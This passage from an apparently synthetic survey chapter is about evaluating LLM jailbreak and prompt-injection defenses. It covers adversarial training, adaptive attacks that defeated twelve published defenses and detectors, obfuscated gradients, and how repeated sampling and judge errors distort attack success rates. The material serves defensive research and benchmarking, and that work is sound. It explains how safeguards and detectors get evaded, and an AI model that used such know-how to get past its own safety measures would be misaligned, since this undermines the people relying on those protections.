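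CAT trains on lists of numbers that match no text, so it was not obvious why it should protect against typed prompts. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) studies this question in a much simpler setting. It uses a *linear transformer*, a simplified version of the usual architecture, which learns in context, meaning that it picks up a task from examples in its prompt. The task is linear regression: given $n$ points with their values, predict the value of a new point. Fu and Wang train the model against perturbations of size $r$ in its embeddings, and test it against an attacker who changes the last $k$ examples by up to $\rho$ in the original input.

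They prove an upper bound on the error under attack:

$$\text{robust risk}\;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{(1+k\rho^2/n^2)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+r^4}\right)+O(1).$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which describe how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. If the singular values stay the same, a larger training radius $r$ makes the fraction smaller. So, at least in this model, training against embedding attacks can protect against input attacks.

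Fu and Wang overstate their result when they say it "clearly explains" why CAT works. Training also determines the singular values, so they may change with $r$, and a falling upper bound doesn't prove that the error itself falls. The theory also assumes an attacker who tries to spoil a numerical prediction, while a jailbreaker wants a particular kind of text.

The bound does suggest a practical change. It is smaller when no singular value is very large or very small, so Fu and Wang add a penalty to CAT's loss:

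$$L_{\text{ER-CAT}}=L_{\text{CAT}}+\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2,$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is the average singular value. Embedding-regularized CAT, or ER-CAT, took 9% to 36% longer to train than CAT on six models.

Fu and Wang report a better trade-off, measuring utility by how often a judge model prefers the answers to those of an older OpenAI model. On Vicuna 7B, this rate rose from 36.7% with CAT to 65.1% with ER-CAT, but all six attacks succeeded more often, with PAIR's success rate rising from 7.8% to 16.0%. On Llama 2 7B, all six attacks succeeded less often and utility fell by under two points. On Llama 3.1 8B, utility fell from 45.7% to 29.7% with little change in robustness. Neither method dominates the other on any of the six models. ER-CAT also gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.5 in CAT, and some of the utility gain on Vicuna may come from that lower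 weight rather than from anything to do with singular values.

Two later methods change other parts of training. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, May 2026) introduced WARDEN, which builds on CAT and CAPO. Most methods weight every adversarial example equally. WARDEN instead minimizes the worst weighted average loss over all weightings within a set distance of equal weights, so harder examples count for more. This concentrates training on the model's weak points, but reweighting the same prompts cannot add kinds of request that are missing from them, which is the problem DAT addresses.

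*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (October 2026) proposed latent adversarial training without a target for the attack. The paper reports that this covers a wider range of behaviors in training and improves robustness "without sacrificing utility". Sheshadri and colleagues had found their own untargeted version much weaker against GCG and prefilling, so results on those two attacks would be the most informative test of this claim.

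### What each method assumes will generalize

R2D2 is based on the assumption that a model that resists optimized suffixes will also resist other attacks. In Dékány and colleagues' tests on Zephyr 7B, GCG's optimized suffixes never succeeded against R2D2, but PAP's persuasive paraphrases succeeded on 65% of behaviors and human-written jailbreaks on 45%.

CAT relies on the assumption that small perturbations of a plain request can represent anything a person might type. On Llama 3 8B, this assumption held for suffixes, with GCG's success rate falling from 47.5% to 7.5%, but not for PAIR, which succeeded on 67.5% of behaviors before training and 70% after.

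LAT assumes that the failures an attacker can cause by altering a model's hidden states include the ones that real prompts cause. Results for the released Llama 3 8B model trained with targeted LAT partly support this. GCG never succeeded against it, but PAIR succeeded on 20% of behaviors and human-written jailbreaks on 25%.

MixAT assumes that PAP's 40 strategies, with some variation around each, represent rewording in general. Although MixAT did not train on PAIR or TAP, each succeeded on only 2.5% of behaviors against its Llama 3 8B model. This required fairly little generalization, because PAP, PAIR and TAP all use a language model to rewrite requests. Inpainting works differently, and it succeeded on most behaviors even against MixAT's GCG variant.

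DAT assumes that the prompts a diffusion model generates resemble the ones attackers will use. A new kind of attack would test this assumption better than Inpainting does.

All of these methods also rely on a short list of harmful requests. Most HarmBench requests are worded as commands, and the trained models partly learned to refuse that style of sentence. When Xhonneux and colleagues chatted with their own models and R2D2's, the models refused commands, even a harmless one to tell a story, but often complied with the same request, harmful or not, when it began with "Could you please". DAT varies the wording far more, but it still takes its harmful replies from 100 HarmBench behaviors, so it depends on refusal of those subjects carrying over to others.

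## Choosing the attacks: fixed sets and adaptive attackers

Researchers who compare defenses usually run a *fixed attack set*, a list of attacks that they choose in advance and use on every defense. The attack programs stay the same, but some of them, such as GCG and PAIR, run a new search against each model. An adaptive attack takes more work because researchers have to design it for one particular defense. One defense described below has an attack success rate of 2% against fixed attacks and 96% against an attacker who searches for weaknesses.

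### Why a fixed set gives only a lower bound

Let $w$ be the worst-case ASR over the fixed set, and let the true vulnerability, $v$, be the worst-case ASR over all attacks that the threat model allows. The second set contains every attack in the first, so

$$w\le v,$$

provided that the judge counts only real successes.

Nobody can measure $v$ by trying every possible prompt. Exact measurement is hard even for image classifiers, where the attacker may only make tiny changes to a picture. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, note that computing the exact figure is NP-hard for a network with a single layer, which means that no known method does it efficiently. Some methods can prove an upper limit on the share of inputs that any allowed attack can break, but this limit is often far too pessimistic to be useful.

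This makes it difficult to prove that one defense is more robust than another. Suppose defense P has a lower worst-case ASR than defense Q, so $w_P<w_Q$. We still know only that $v_P\ge w_P$ and $v_Q\ge w_Q$, so either defense could be the more vulnerable one. Proving that P is more robust would require an upper limit on $v_P$ below $w_Q$, and running attacks never gives an upper limit. A high worst-case ASR is therefore strong evidence against a defense, while a low one is only weak evidence for it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this an asymmetry, because one successful attack is enough to refute a defense, but its designer has to show that no attack can succeed.

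An invented example shows how a ranking can reverse. It tests two defenses against three attacks on ten behaviors, and the table lists, by number, the behaviors that each attack breaks.

| | Suffix attack | Paraphrase attack | Worst case with two attacks | Translation attack | Worst case with three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1, 2 | 20% | 2 to 8 | 80% |
| Q | 1 to 3 | 2 to 4 | 40% | 4 | 40% |

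If P and Q are equally useful, P dominates Q when the researcher runs only the first two attacks, but Q dominates P once the researcher adds the translation attack. The size of P's original lead did not prevent this reversal, because the translation attack exploits a weakness that the other two attacks do not test.

A low worst-case ASR may mean that a defense has few weaknesses, but other explanations are common. For example, the defense may have been trained on the attacks in the set, the search may have been too short, or the defense may block the signal that guides the search without fixing the weakness.

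### Training on the tested attack

*MixAT* includes a clear case of a defense doing best against the attack it was trained on. On Zephyr 7B, Dékány and colleagues compared R2D2, which trains on GCG suffixes, with training on PAP's paraphrases alone. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Attack | Undefended | R2D2 | PAP training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 85.0 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| PAP | 87.5 | 65.0 | 2.5 |
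| TAP | 85.0 | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| PAIR | 97.5 | 7.5 | 15.0 |
| AutoDAN | 90.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 100.0 | 45.0 | 57.5 |
| Plain requests | 85.0 | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Worst case | 100.0 | 77.5 | 77.5 |

Testing only GCG would have put R2D2 first by 55 points, while testing only PAP would have put PAP training first by 62.5 points. With all seven attacks, the two methods tie, because each failed against at least one attack on 31 of the 40 behaviors.

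Both methods learned some general robustness. R2D2's training did not include PAIR, yet it cut PAIR's success rate from 97.5% to 7.5%. But an attacker can pick whichever attack still works, so large gains against five attacks offer little protection if a sixth succeeds on most behaviors.

The same caution applies to MixAT and its GCG variant, because the test set includes the attacks used to train them. Better evidence comes from *held-out attacks*, which nobody used to train or tune the defense. Inpainting is one example, from Hu and colleagues' retest of the GCG variant.

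### Short searches and blocked signals: image classifiers, 2018 to 2020

Researchers learned about the other two problems from image classifiers, several years before they began studying jailbreaks. The standard attack on a classifier follows the gradient, changing the pixels a little at a time. A defense can block this attack by making the gradient useless, without making the model any more robust.

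Athalye and colleagues called this problem *obfuscated gradients*. They examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all presented as robust to white-box attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and their new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training, including that of Mądry and colleagues.

The gradients failed in three ways. Some defenses added a step, such as rounding, that has no useful gradient. Others added randomness, so a gradient computed on one run was wrong for the next. The rest passed the image through so many repeated computations that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew without limit. For each problem, Athalye and colleagues found a way to recover a usable search signal, for example by averaging over many random runs.

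One of the broken defenses, thermometer encoding, at first looked like a Pareto improvement. It replaces each color value in an image with a row of ones and zeros. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack, while adversarial training alone had 47% in Athalye and colleagues' tests. The designers' attack was adapted to the encoding but fairly weak. A stronger attack reduced the combination's accuracy to 30%, so adding the encoding had made adversarial training less effective.

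The designers of another defense, which randomly switches off parts of the network, had tested it with an attack that takes a single gradient step. When Athalye and colleagues took many steps and averaged over ten random runs at each step, accuracy fell to 0%. The designers of a third defense, which randomly resizes and pads images, had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

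#### Warning signs and their limits

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack has failed because of a bad gradient:

- a single-step attack does better than one that takes many steps;
- a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack;
- an attacker who may change the image without limit still fails on some images;
- random guessing finds successful inputs where the gradient attack finds none;
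- allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.

The second sign appeared in the original results for thermometer encoding. Attack images prepared on a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

These signs can expose a bad test, but their absence does not show that a test was good. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found that researchers had begun to treat the list as sufficient, although it does not fit every case of obfuscation.

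The second sign is also less informative for language models. In the image tests, white-box and black-box attackers choose from the same small set of changes, so the white-box attacker should do at least as well. But GCG and PAIR produce very different kinds of text, so if PAIR beats GCG, the gradient may be obfuscated, or the model may just resist suffixes better than paraphrases.

#### AutoAttack and RobustBench

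After 2018, authors of new defenses began to include adaptive attacks in their own papers. This did not solve the problem. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, took thirteen defenses from leading conferences whose authors had tried such attacks, and got around all thirteen. No single strategy would have worked on every defense, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks "*cannot* be automated". (*Claudini* (2026) now proposes the opposite, that AI agents should search for attacks as a minimum requirement in every evaluation of a defense.)

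Others tried to make the fixed set stronger. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which needs no tuning by the user. They ran it on more than 50 published models and, in all but one case, measured lower robustness than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten points.

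RobustBench is a public leaderboard built around AutoAttack. To make this fixed test trustworthy, Croce and colleagues excluded classifiers with zero gradients, with randomness, or with an optimization loop that runs on each input, because standard attacks tend to fail on these for reasons other than robustness. They also invited outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. The leaderboard shows the AutoAttack result in one column and the lowest accuracy anyone has achieved in another.

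AutoAttack prints a warning if its black-box attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below what its white-box attacks achieved. One model that triggered this warning had a reported accuracy of 52.4% under attack. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%, and running the same black-box attack from 30 random starting points instead of one reduced it further, to 7.4%.

To rank dozens of defenses on equal terms, the leaderboard had to exclude some kinds of defense. In Croce and colleagues' analysis of the leaderboard, every highly robust model was noticeably less accurate on ordinary images than a standard, undefended model, so none was a Pareto improvement over it.

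Language models do not yet have an equivalent of AutoAttack. Researchers have not agreed on a small set of allowed changes to a prompt, and searching over tokens is slow. Nasr and colleagues think gradient attacks on text are still unreliable, and they generally recommend attacks that work on the text directly.

### Twelve language-model defenses against stronger attackers

Nasr and colleagues argue that language-model defenses had come to be evaluated less well than image defenses were a decade earlier. Many papers reused a fixed list of old jailbreaks or ran a standard attack such as GCG with a small budget. In October 2025 they published retests of twelve defenses, most of which had attack success rates near zero in the original papers.

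The defenses belong to four groups:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add instructions or markers to the prompt.
- Circuit breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate model to detect attacks.
- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

For each defense, the researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to work. One attack was a search in which a language model proposed new attack texts, a second model scored the results, and the best texts seeded the next round, with up to 800 queries per scenario. Another used reinforcement learning. An attacker model tried a text, received the response and a score, and tried again, for five rounds in each of 32 sessions, with training updates along the way. This attacker also received the methods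 section of the defense's paper. The researchers used GCG only against RPO. More than 500 people also took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The attackers' access varied by attack. GCG needs white-box access, and the reinforcement-learning attack used the model's token probabilities for its scores. Against the detectors, the search attack received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. That feedback helps a lot, and an outsider might not get it from a deployed product.

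#### Before and after

Attack success rates rose sharply under adaptive attack. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a test environment in which an AI agent uses tools such as email and Slack while reading text that may contain planted instructions. When Nasr and colleagues ran the test themselves, AgentDojo's standard attack template succeeded 5% of the time and the search attack 96% of the time. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and in every case tested against StruQ, and it also broke circuit breakers.

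Eight of the setups used the same 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The table compares the standard template with the search attack on two models from 2025, in percent.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, template | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, template | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 |
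| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

(For Protect AI, the researchers left out some scenarios in which the attack could not work.)

On GPT-5 Mini the template never succeeded, even with no defense, so a 0% success rate with that template would not show that a new defense works on that model. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the template could not distinguish PIGuard from MELON, but their scores differed by 18 points under the search attack. PIGuard did best under that attack, but the agent completed 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard and 74% without it.

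Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defenses "offer no robustness improvement beyond the undefended model". That fits the results on Gemini better than those on GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate from 75% to 47%, although the search varies a lot from run to run. The researchers expect that a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

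Tests of MELON give an estimate of how much an attacker gains from knowing the defense. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions again. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. Most of the attack's success came from persistent search, and knowing the design added 19 percentage points.

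The measured success rate also depended on how many queries the attacker could make. With MELON on GPT-5 Mini, half of the successful attacks needed more than about 110 queries, so stopping there would have given a success rate of roughly 36% instead of 71%. But the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

#### People against automated search

People and the search attack both attempted 29 of the scenarios. The search succeeded on 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded on every one. People may therefore break a defense that survives an automated search, and Nasr and colleagues recommend that authors spend some time trying to break their own defenses by hand.

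However, the gap between 69% and 100% exaggerates the difference in skill. It compares a single run of the search with up to several hundred people, only one of whom had to succeed. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two succeeded less often than the search. Several independent runs of the search would probably have narrowed the gap.

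### Why tailored results are hard to compare

Nasr and colleagues warn that their attack success rates are not necessarily comparable across defenses. They followed each defense's original test procedure where they could, so the benchmarks differ, and so do the attacks. StruQ's 100% is the rate at which the attacker got the model to produce a particular phrase, while RPO's 98% is the rate at which the attacker got harmful content, so the two-point gap does not show that RPO is the better defense.

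Even on a single benchmark, the result of an attack tailored to a defense depends on the skill and effort of whoever designed the attack. If one defense resists an afternoon's work by its own author and another falls to a specialist after a month, the first will have the better score but may well be the weaker defense. Authors also have an incentive, which they may not notice, to attack their own method less effectively.

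In the competition, participants' success rate per submission was higher with PromptGuard than without it on five of six model settings. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 23.8% with the defense and 9.3% without. The rates probably depend on who submitted what, since some participants were experts and others sent in the same text many times. PromptGuard is a detector and is unlikely to have made the agent easier to attack.

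Researchers can reduce these differences by testing every method under common conditions with a strong attack tailored to it. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) does this for several jailbreak detectors. The researchers set each detector to raise false alarms on 5% of harmless prompts and reported its result under the strongest tailored attack they tried. One detector, HiddenDetect, caught almost none of the tailored attacks, and 90% of them both evaded it and got harmful output from Vicuna, an older open model. Attacking every method is fairer than attacking only the rivals, but the ranking still depends on how hard the researchers worked on each attack.

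Fixed sets avoid this problem because every defense faces the same attack programs with the same settings. They also take fewer resources to run and are easier for others to repeat. They remain useful for ranking defenses, as long as readers don't treat the score as a defense's true vulnerability.

### What a shared set can show: three Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Each model faced the TAP and PAP attacks on the same 7,826 harmful requests, and the same panel of models judged which attempts succeeded. Across both attacks, the success rate was 2.72% for Fable 5, 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1.

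This is good evidence that Fable 5 was the hardest of the three to break with these two attacks. It also shows that a newer model can be easier to break than its predecessor. Without a shared set, a reader could blame the difference on easier requests or a more lenient judge.

The ranking of the other two models is less certain because the rates above are averages over attempts. A determined attacker would try both attacks, so worst-case ASR is the better measure. Franco's counts are enough to calculate its possible range.

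| Model | TAP | PAP | Average | Possible worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 5.0% | 0.4% | 2.7% | 5.0% to 5.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.5% | 3.0% | 5.8% | 8.5% to 11.5% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.8% | 7.6% | 8.2% | 8.8% to 16.4% |

The lower end of each range applies if PAP broke only requests that TAP also broke, and the upper end if the two attacks never broke the same request. Fable 5 is the most robust in every case. But the ranges for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 overlap, so either could have the higher worst-case ASR. Their ranking by average also reverses under a more lenient rule for counting the judges' votes.

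The attacks also differed, because Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two and used a newer language model to write the attacks. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success by a similar factor for both attacks. But PAP succeeded 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, and TAP only 1.7 times as often, so the newer attacker probably doesn't explain the whole difference. However, PAP gets one attempt with no feedback, so it may depend more than TAP does on how well the attacker writes. Franco had not rerun the tests on Fable 5 with the newer attacker, which would show how much of the difference it caused.

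Fable 5's low score also has more than one cause. It returned an empty reply to 44% of attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8 and 24% for Fable 5.1. Among attempts that got a reply, TAP's success rates are similar, at 9.7% for Fable 5, 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. PAP's still differ widely, at 0.7% for Fable 5, 3.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1. An empty reply does stop the attack, so it is right to count it as a failed attack. But a model that often returns empty replies may do the same to ordinary users, and a test made up of harmful requests cannot detect that.

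Franco also ran a family of fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play templates, on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. These succeeded on 0.17% and 0.04% of attempts, respectively, so someone who used only the disguises would have concluded that both models were nearly unbreakable. TAP and PAP are general attacks too, and Franco did not tailor them to any safeguard in these models, so all of the rates are best read as lower bounds.

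### A workable combination

Fixed sets and adaptive attacks have different weaknesses, so a good evaluation uses both. It starts with a fixed set, using the same behaviors, attacks, settings and judge for every method. The set should include several families of attack, and each attack should work reasonably well on the undefended model, since an attack that already fails there can't be used to measure a defense's benefit.

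An attack's strength has to be checked on each model separately. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) chose its shared set of attacks by first trying many on six models. One attack, confusingly named Adaptive, succeeded 100% of the time on Llama 3, 44% on Claude Sonnet 4, 9% on GPT-4o and 2% on Llama 2. GPTFuzzer did better on GPT-4o, at 34%, but succeeded only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4. A set chosen for its average success over several models can therefore be weak on the model being tested.

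Authors should state which attacks each method used in training or tuning, and report results separately for held-out attacks, meaning those that none of the methods used. In the Zephyr 7B comparison above, this excludes GCG and PAP, leaving the human-written jailbreaks as the strongest attack on both methods. Holding out a whole family of attacks is better than holding out a single attack, because a defense trained on one paraphrasing attack has an advantage against other paraphrasing attacks.

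Each method then needs an attack tailored to it. Athalye and colleagues compare this to testing a model on fresh data, since designers who change the defense afterward need a new attack on the new version. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) shows why the designers' first tailored attack may not be enough. JBShield looks for signs of a jailbreak in a model's hidden states. Its reported attack success rate on Llama 3 8B was 0%, even against a version of GCG modified to evade it. Derya and Sunar modified GCG differently and succeeded 46.2% of the time on average over five settings. They then proposed a replacement defense and attacked it with full knowledge of how it works, and their best attack succeeded 7% of the time. That result is much more informative than the replacement's near-perfect score at detecting the earlier attack, though outsiders may still find stronger attacks than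 its designers did.

Researchers can use tailored attacks in a comparison without matching the effort exactly. They can take the new method's worst result over all attacks, including the tailored one, and compare it with the rival's result on the shared set alone. If the new method still does better, the difference can't come from attacking the rival harder. If it does better only after they add a tailored attack on the rival, the result depends on whether they tried equally hard to break both methods. This rule removes one source of bias, but it doesn't turn a lower bound into a guarantee.

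All of these results need a stated budget that covers the number of queries, steps, restarts and independent runs, and the attacker's access. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) call for researchers to fix the number of attempts before the test. Plotting attack success against the number of queries is better still, because the curve shows whether the attack was still improving when the researchers stopped it.

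An attack budget should reflect the resources a real attacker could use. Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on computation, noting that a defense is no more robust if breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues take a similar view of defenses that a cluster of GPUs can break in a day. By that standard, the 7% success rate is the most important result for Derya and Sunar's replacement. The attack also needed 13 times as much computation as before, but if an ordinary GCG run takes about 20 minutes, as in HarmBench's tests, that is only a little over four hours on one GPU.

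## Scoring attack success so that two methods can be compared

Attack success rates for two defenses may not be comparable even when both face the same attacks on the same behaviors. One researcher may give the attacker a single try at each behavior while another allows hundreds, and their judges may make different mistakes. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions that together make comparing attack success rates meaningful.

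They explain the conditions with a medical example. Suppose researchers compare two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the standard one. The comparison would be little help in deciding which treatment is better, however many patients took part. An ASR, like a survival rate, estimates an underlying probability. The first condition, *conceptual coherence*, is that the two probabilities make sense to compare. The second, *measurement validity*, is that each ASR measures its probability accurately.

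To define that probability, a researcher must specify what counts as success, which harmful requests matter, and what the attacker may do. A paper's judge only approximates the definition of success, and its list of behaviors approximates the set of harmful requests that matter. Most of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples compare attacks, but the same arithmetic applies to defenses.

### How many tries the attacker gets

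As with repeated samples of a prompt, if each try at a behavior has an independent chance $p$ of success, at least one of $K$ tries succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

With $p=0.01$, this is 1% for one try, 39% for 50 tries and 98% for 392 tries.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues proposed Generation Exploitation, which leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that the model uses to generate text, such as *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of words is. On Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported an attack success rate of 89% for their method and 31% for GCG. But for each request, their method generated eight replies under each of 49 settings, 392 in total, and was judged on the one that a scoring model rated highest. GCG was judged on a single reply, generated using the suffix from the last of its 500 steps. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer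 test would have let GCG try 392 of the suffixes it produced during those steps.

Across 49 replies to each request under every setting, the chance that a single reply succeeded stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures. The chance that at least one of the 49 succeeded rose steadily with temperature. A higher temperature made many requests less likely to succeed, but it raised others from almost no chance to a small one, which made at least one success in 49 tries much more likely for those requests.

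The number of tries can also hide or exaggerate the benefit of a defense. Suppose each try succeeds 10% of the time against defense A and 1% of the time against defense B. With one try, the ASRs are 10% and 1%. With 50 tries they are 99.5% and 39.5%, and with 392 tries both exceed 98%. Each of these comparisons is fair, and each describes an attacker willing to make that many tries. Comparing A's result after 50 tries with B's after one would be unfair.

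Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested two attacks on Vicuna 7B with 50 harmful requests and found that the ranking reversed when both attacks were allowed the same number of replies. One attack, which rewrote each request repeatedly and could generate up to 25 replies, succeeded on 64% of requests. The other, DeepInception, which used a fixed fictional template and got one reply, succeeded on 32%. When both could generate up to five replies, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%. The number of replies may not explain the whole reversal, because the rewriting attack also went from five separate searches to one.

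Scores with the same name may not be comparable. Some papers use "Top-1" for the share of behaviors broken by at least one of several templates, and others use it for the success rate of the single best template. If one template breaks behaviors 1 to 3 out of ten and another breaks behaviors 4 to 6, the first definition gives 60% and the second gives 30%.

#### Behaviors are not equally easy to break

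The formula above applies to one behavior at a time. Using a test set's average one-try ASR in it usually gives too high a result. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that Best-of-N succeeded on an undefended Llama model 11.3% of the time with one try and on 89.0% of behaviors with 100 tries. If every behavior had an 11.3% chance per try, 100 tries would have broken practically all of them. But some behaviors broke on nearly every try, and others rarely or never.

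*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows for this by letting $p$ vary between behaviors according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. The expected ASR after $N$ tries is then

$$\mathrm{ASR}(N)=1-\frac{B(a,\,b+N)}{B(a,\,b)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function. With $a=1$ and $b=99$, the average chance per try is 1%, as in the earlier example, but 392 tries break 80% of behaviors instead of 98%. Even this model did not fit the data in *Depth, Not Breadth* until the researchers added a group of behaviors that never break.

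It is safer to record many tries and count. If $c$ of $n$ recorded tries at a behavior succeeded, an unbiased estimate of the chance of success within $k$ tries is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses this estimate, which is the share of all possible groups of $k$ recorded tries that contain at least one success. With one success in 100 tries and $k=50$, the estimate is 50%, because half of all such groups include the successful try. The simpler formula $1-(1-p)^k$, with $p=0.01$, is biased and gives 39.5%.

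### Repeating the plain request

Since extra tries help so much, a jailbreak has to beat the unmodified request repeated the same number of times. Chouldechova and colleagues tested repetition alone on 160 requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues, who had measured a 31% success rate on Llama 2 7B Chat with one reply per request. When Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 replies to each unmodified request at a very high temperature of 2.0, at least one reply succeeded for 83% of requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks Chu and colleagues compared had scored 88% with about 50 tries, and most had scored below 60%. The two teams used different judges, but this rough comparison suggests that much of the jailbreaks' apparent success came from repetition.

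Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that the 83% is too high as a measure of real harm. They sent Llama 2 7B Chat 50 plain requests, 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models. The share of requests with at least one successful reply was 100% when scored by a search for refusal phrases, 80% by a trained classifier, and 50% by a language model that graded how useful the replies were. An informal check by hand gave about 42%. The classifier came from Huang and colleagues, whose judge Chouldechova and colleagues also used. Replies at a temperature of 2.0 are also more likely to be incoherent.

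Still, 42% is high for a model that refused all 50 requests when asked once. A defense tested on one reply per request, or with randomness switched off, may therefore look much safer than it is against an attacker who keeps regenerating the reply.

### What counts as a success

Early papers often counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. This rule is easy to apply and repeatable, but a reply can avoid refusing and still be useless. Across three models, Nguyen and colleagues found that translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time by this rule, but 2.7% of the time when a model graded usefulness. Translation ranked first of eight attacks under the refusal rule and last when graded on usefulness. In 31 of 50 replies they checked, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English.

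Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed a judge to measure usefulness. It asks a language model whether the reply refuses, then asks it to rate how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 1 to 5. As Nguyen and colleagues write it out, the score is

$$(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8},$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, $s$ is the rating for specificity and $c$ the rating for convincingness. The result runs from 0 to 1, and an empty answer gets 0 just as a refusal does.

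Souly and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of 1,361 replies, on a scale from 0 to 1. Searching for refusal phrases overstated the harm by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT and HarmBench's judge were each within about 0.02. The first error is so large partly because jailbreaks can make a model less capable. When they applied 37 jailbreaks to a model without safety training, which would have answered without them, the jailbreaks best at overcoming refusals tended to produce worse answers. The same jailbreaks tended to lower GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions.

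To calculate a success rate, researchers must turn this score into a yes or no. Nguyen and colleagues count scores above 0.5 as successes. A reply rated 3 for both qualities scores exactly 0.5 and fails, while one rated 4 and 3 scores 0.625 and succeeds. Reporting only the average score would lose different information. Ten replies that each score 0.5 have the same average as five perfect scores and five zeros, but the first set has an ASR of 0% and the second 50%.

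Judges differ in the threshold they use for success. JADES, a newer judge that splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answers, counts any score of about 0.25 or higher as at least a partial success. A defense that makes a model give weak, partial help could therefore have a low attack success rate (ASR) with one judge and a high one with another. Reporting the ASR at several thresholds would show whether a ranking depends on the threshold.

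### When the judge makes mistakes

Even with a clear definition of success, judges misclassify some replies. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If the true success rate is $\alpha$ and each behavior gets one try, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

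Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are equally vulnerable and the judge is equally accurate on both, yet their expected ASRs differ by 14 points. The table adds the error rates that their figures imply.

| | True success rate | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50% | 76% | 16% | 80% | 46% |
| System B | 50% | 90% | 30% | 80% | 60% |

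The judge produces more false negatives than false positives when scoring attacks on method A, and the reverse is true for method B. Testing more behaviors would not correct these errors, because they come from the judging.

A researcher who knows both error rates can correct the score by rearranging the formula:

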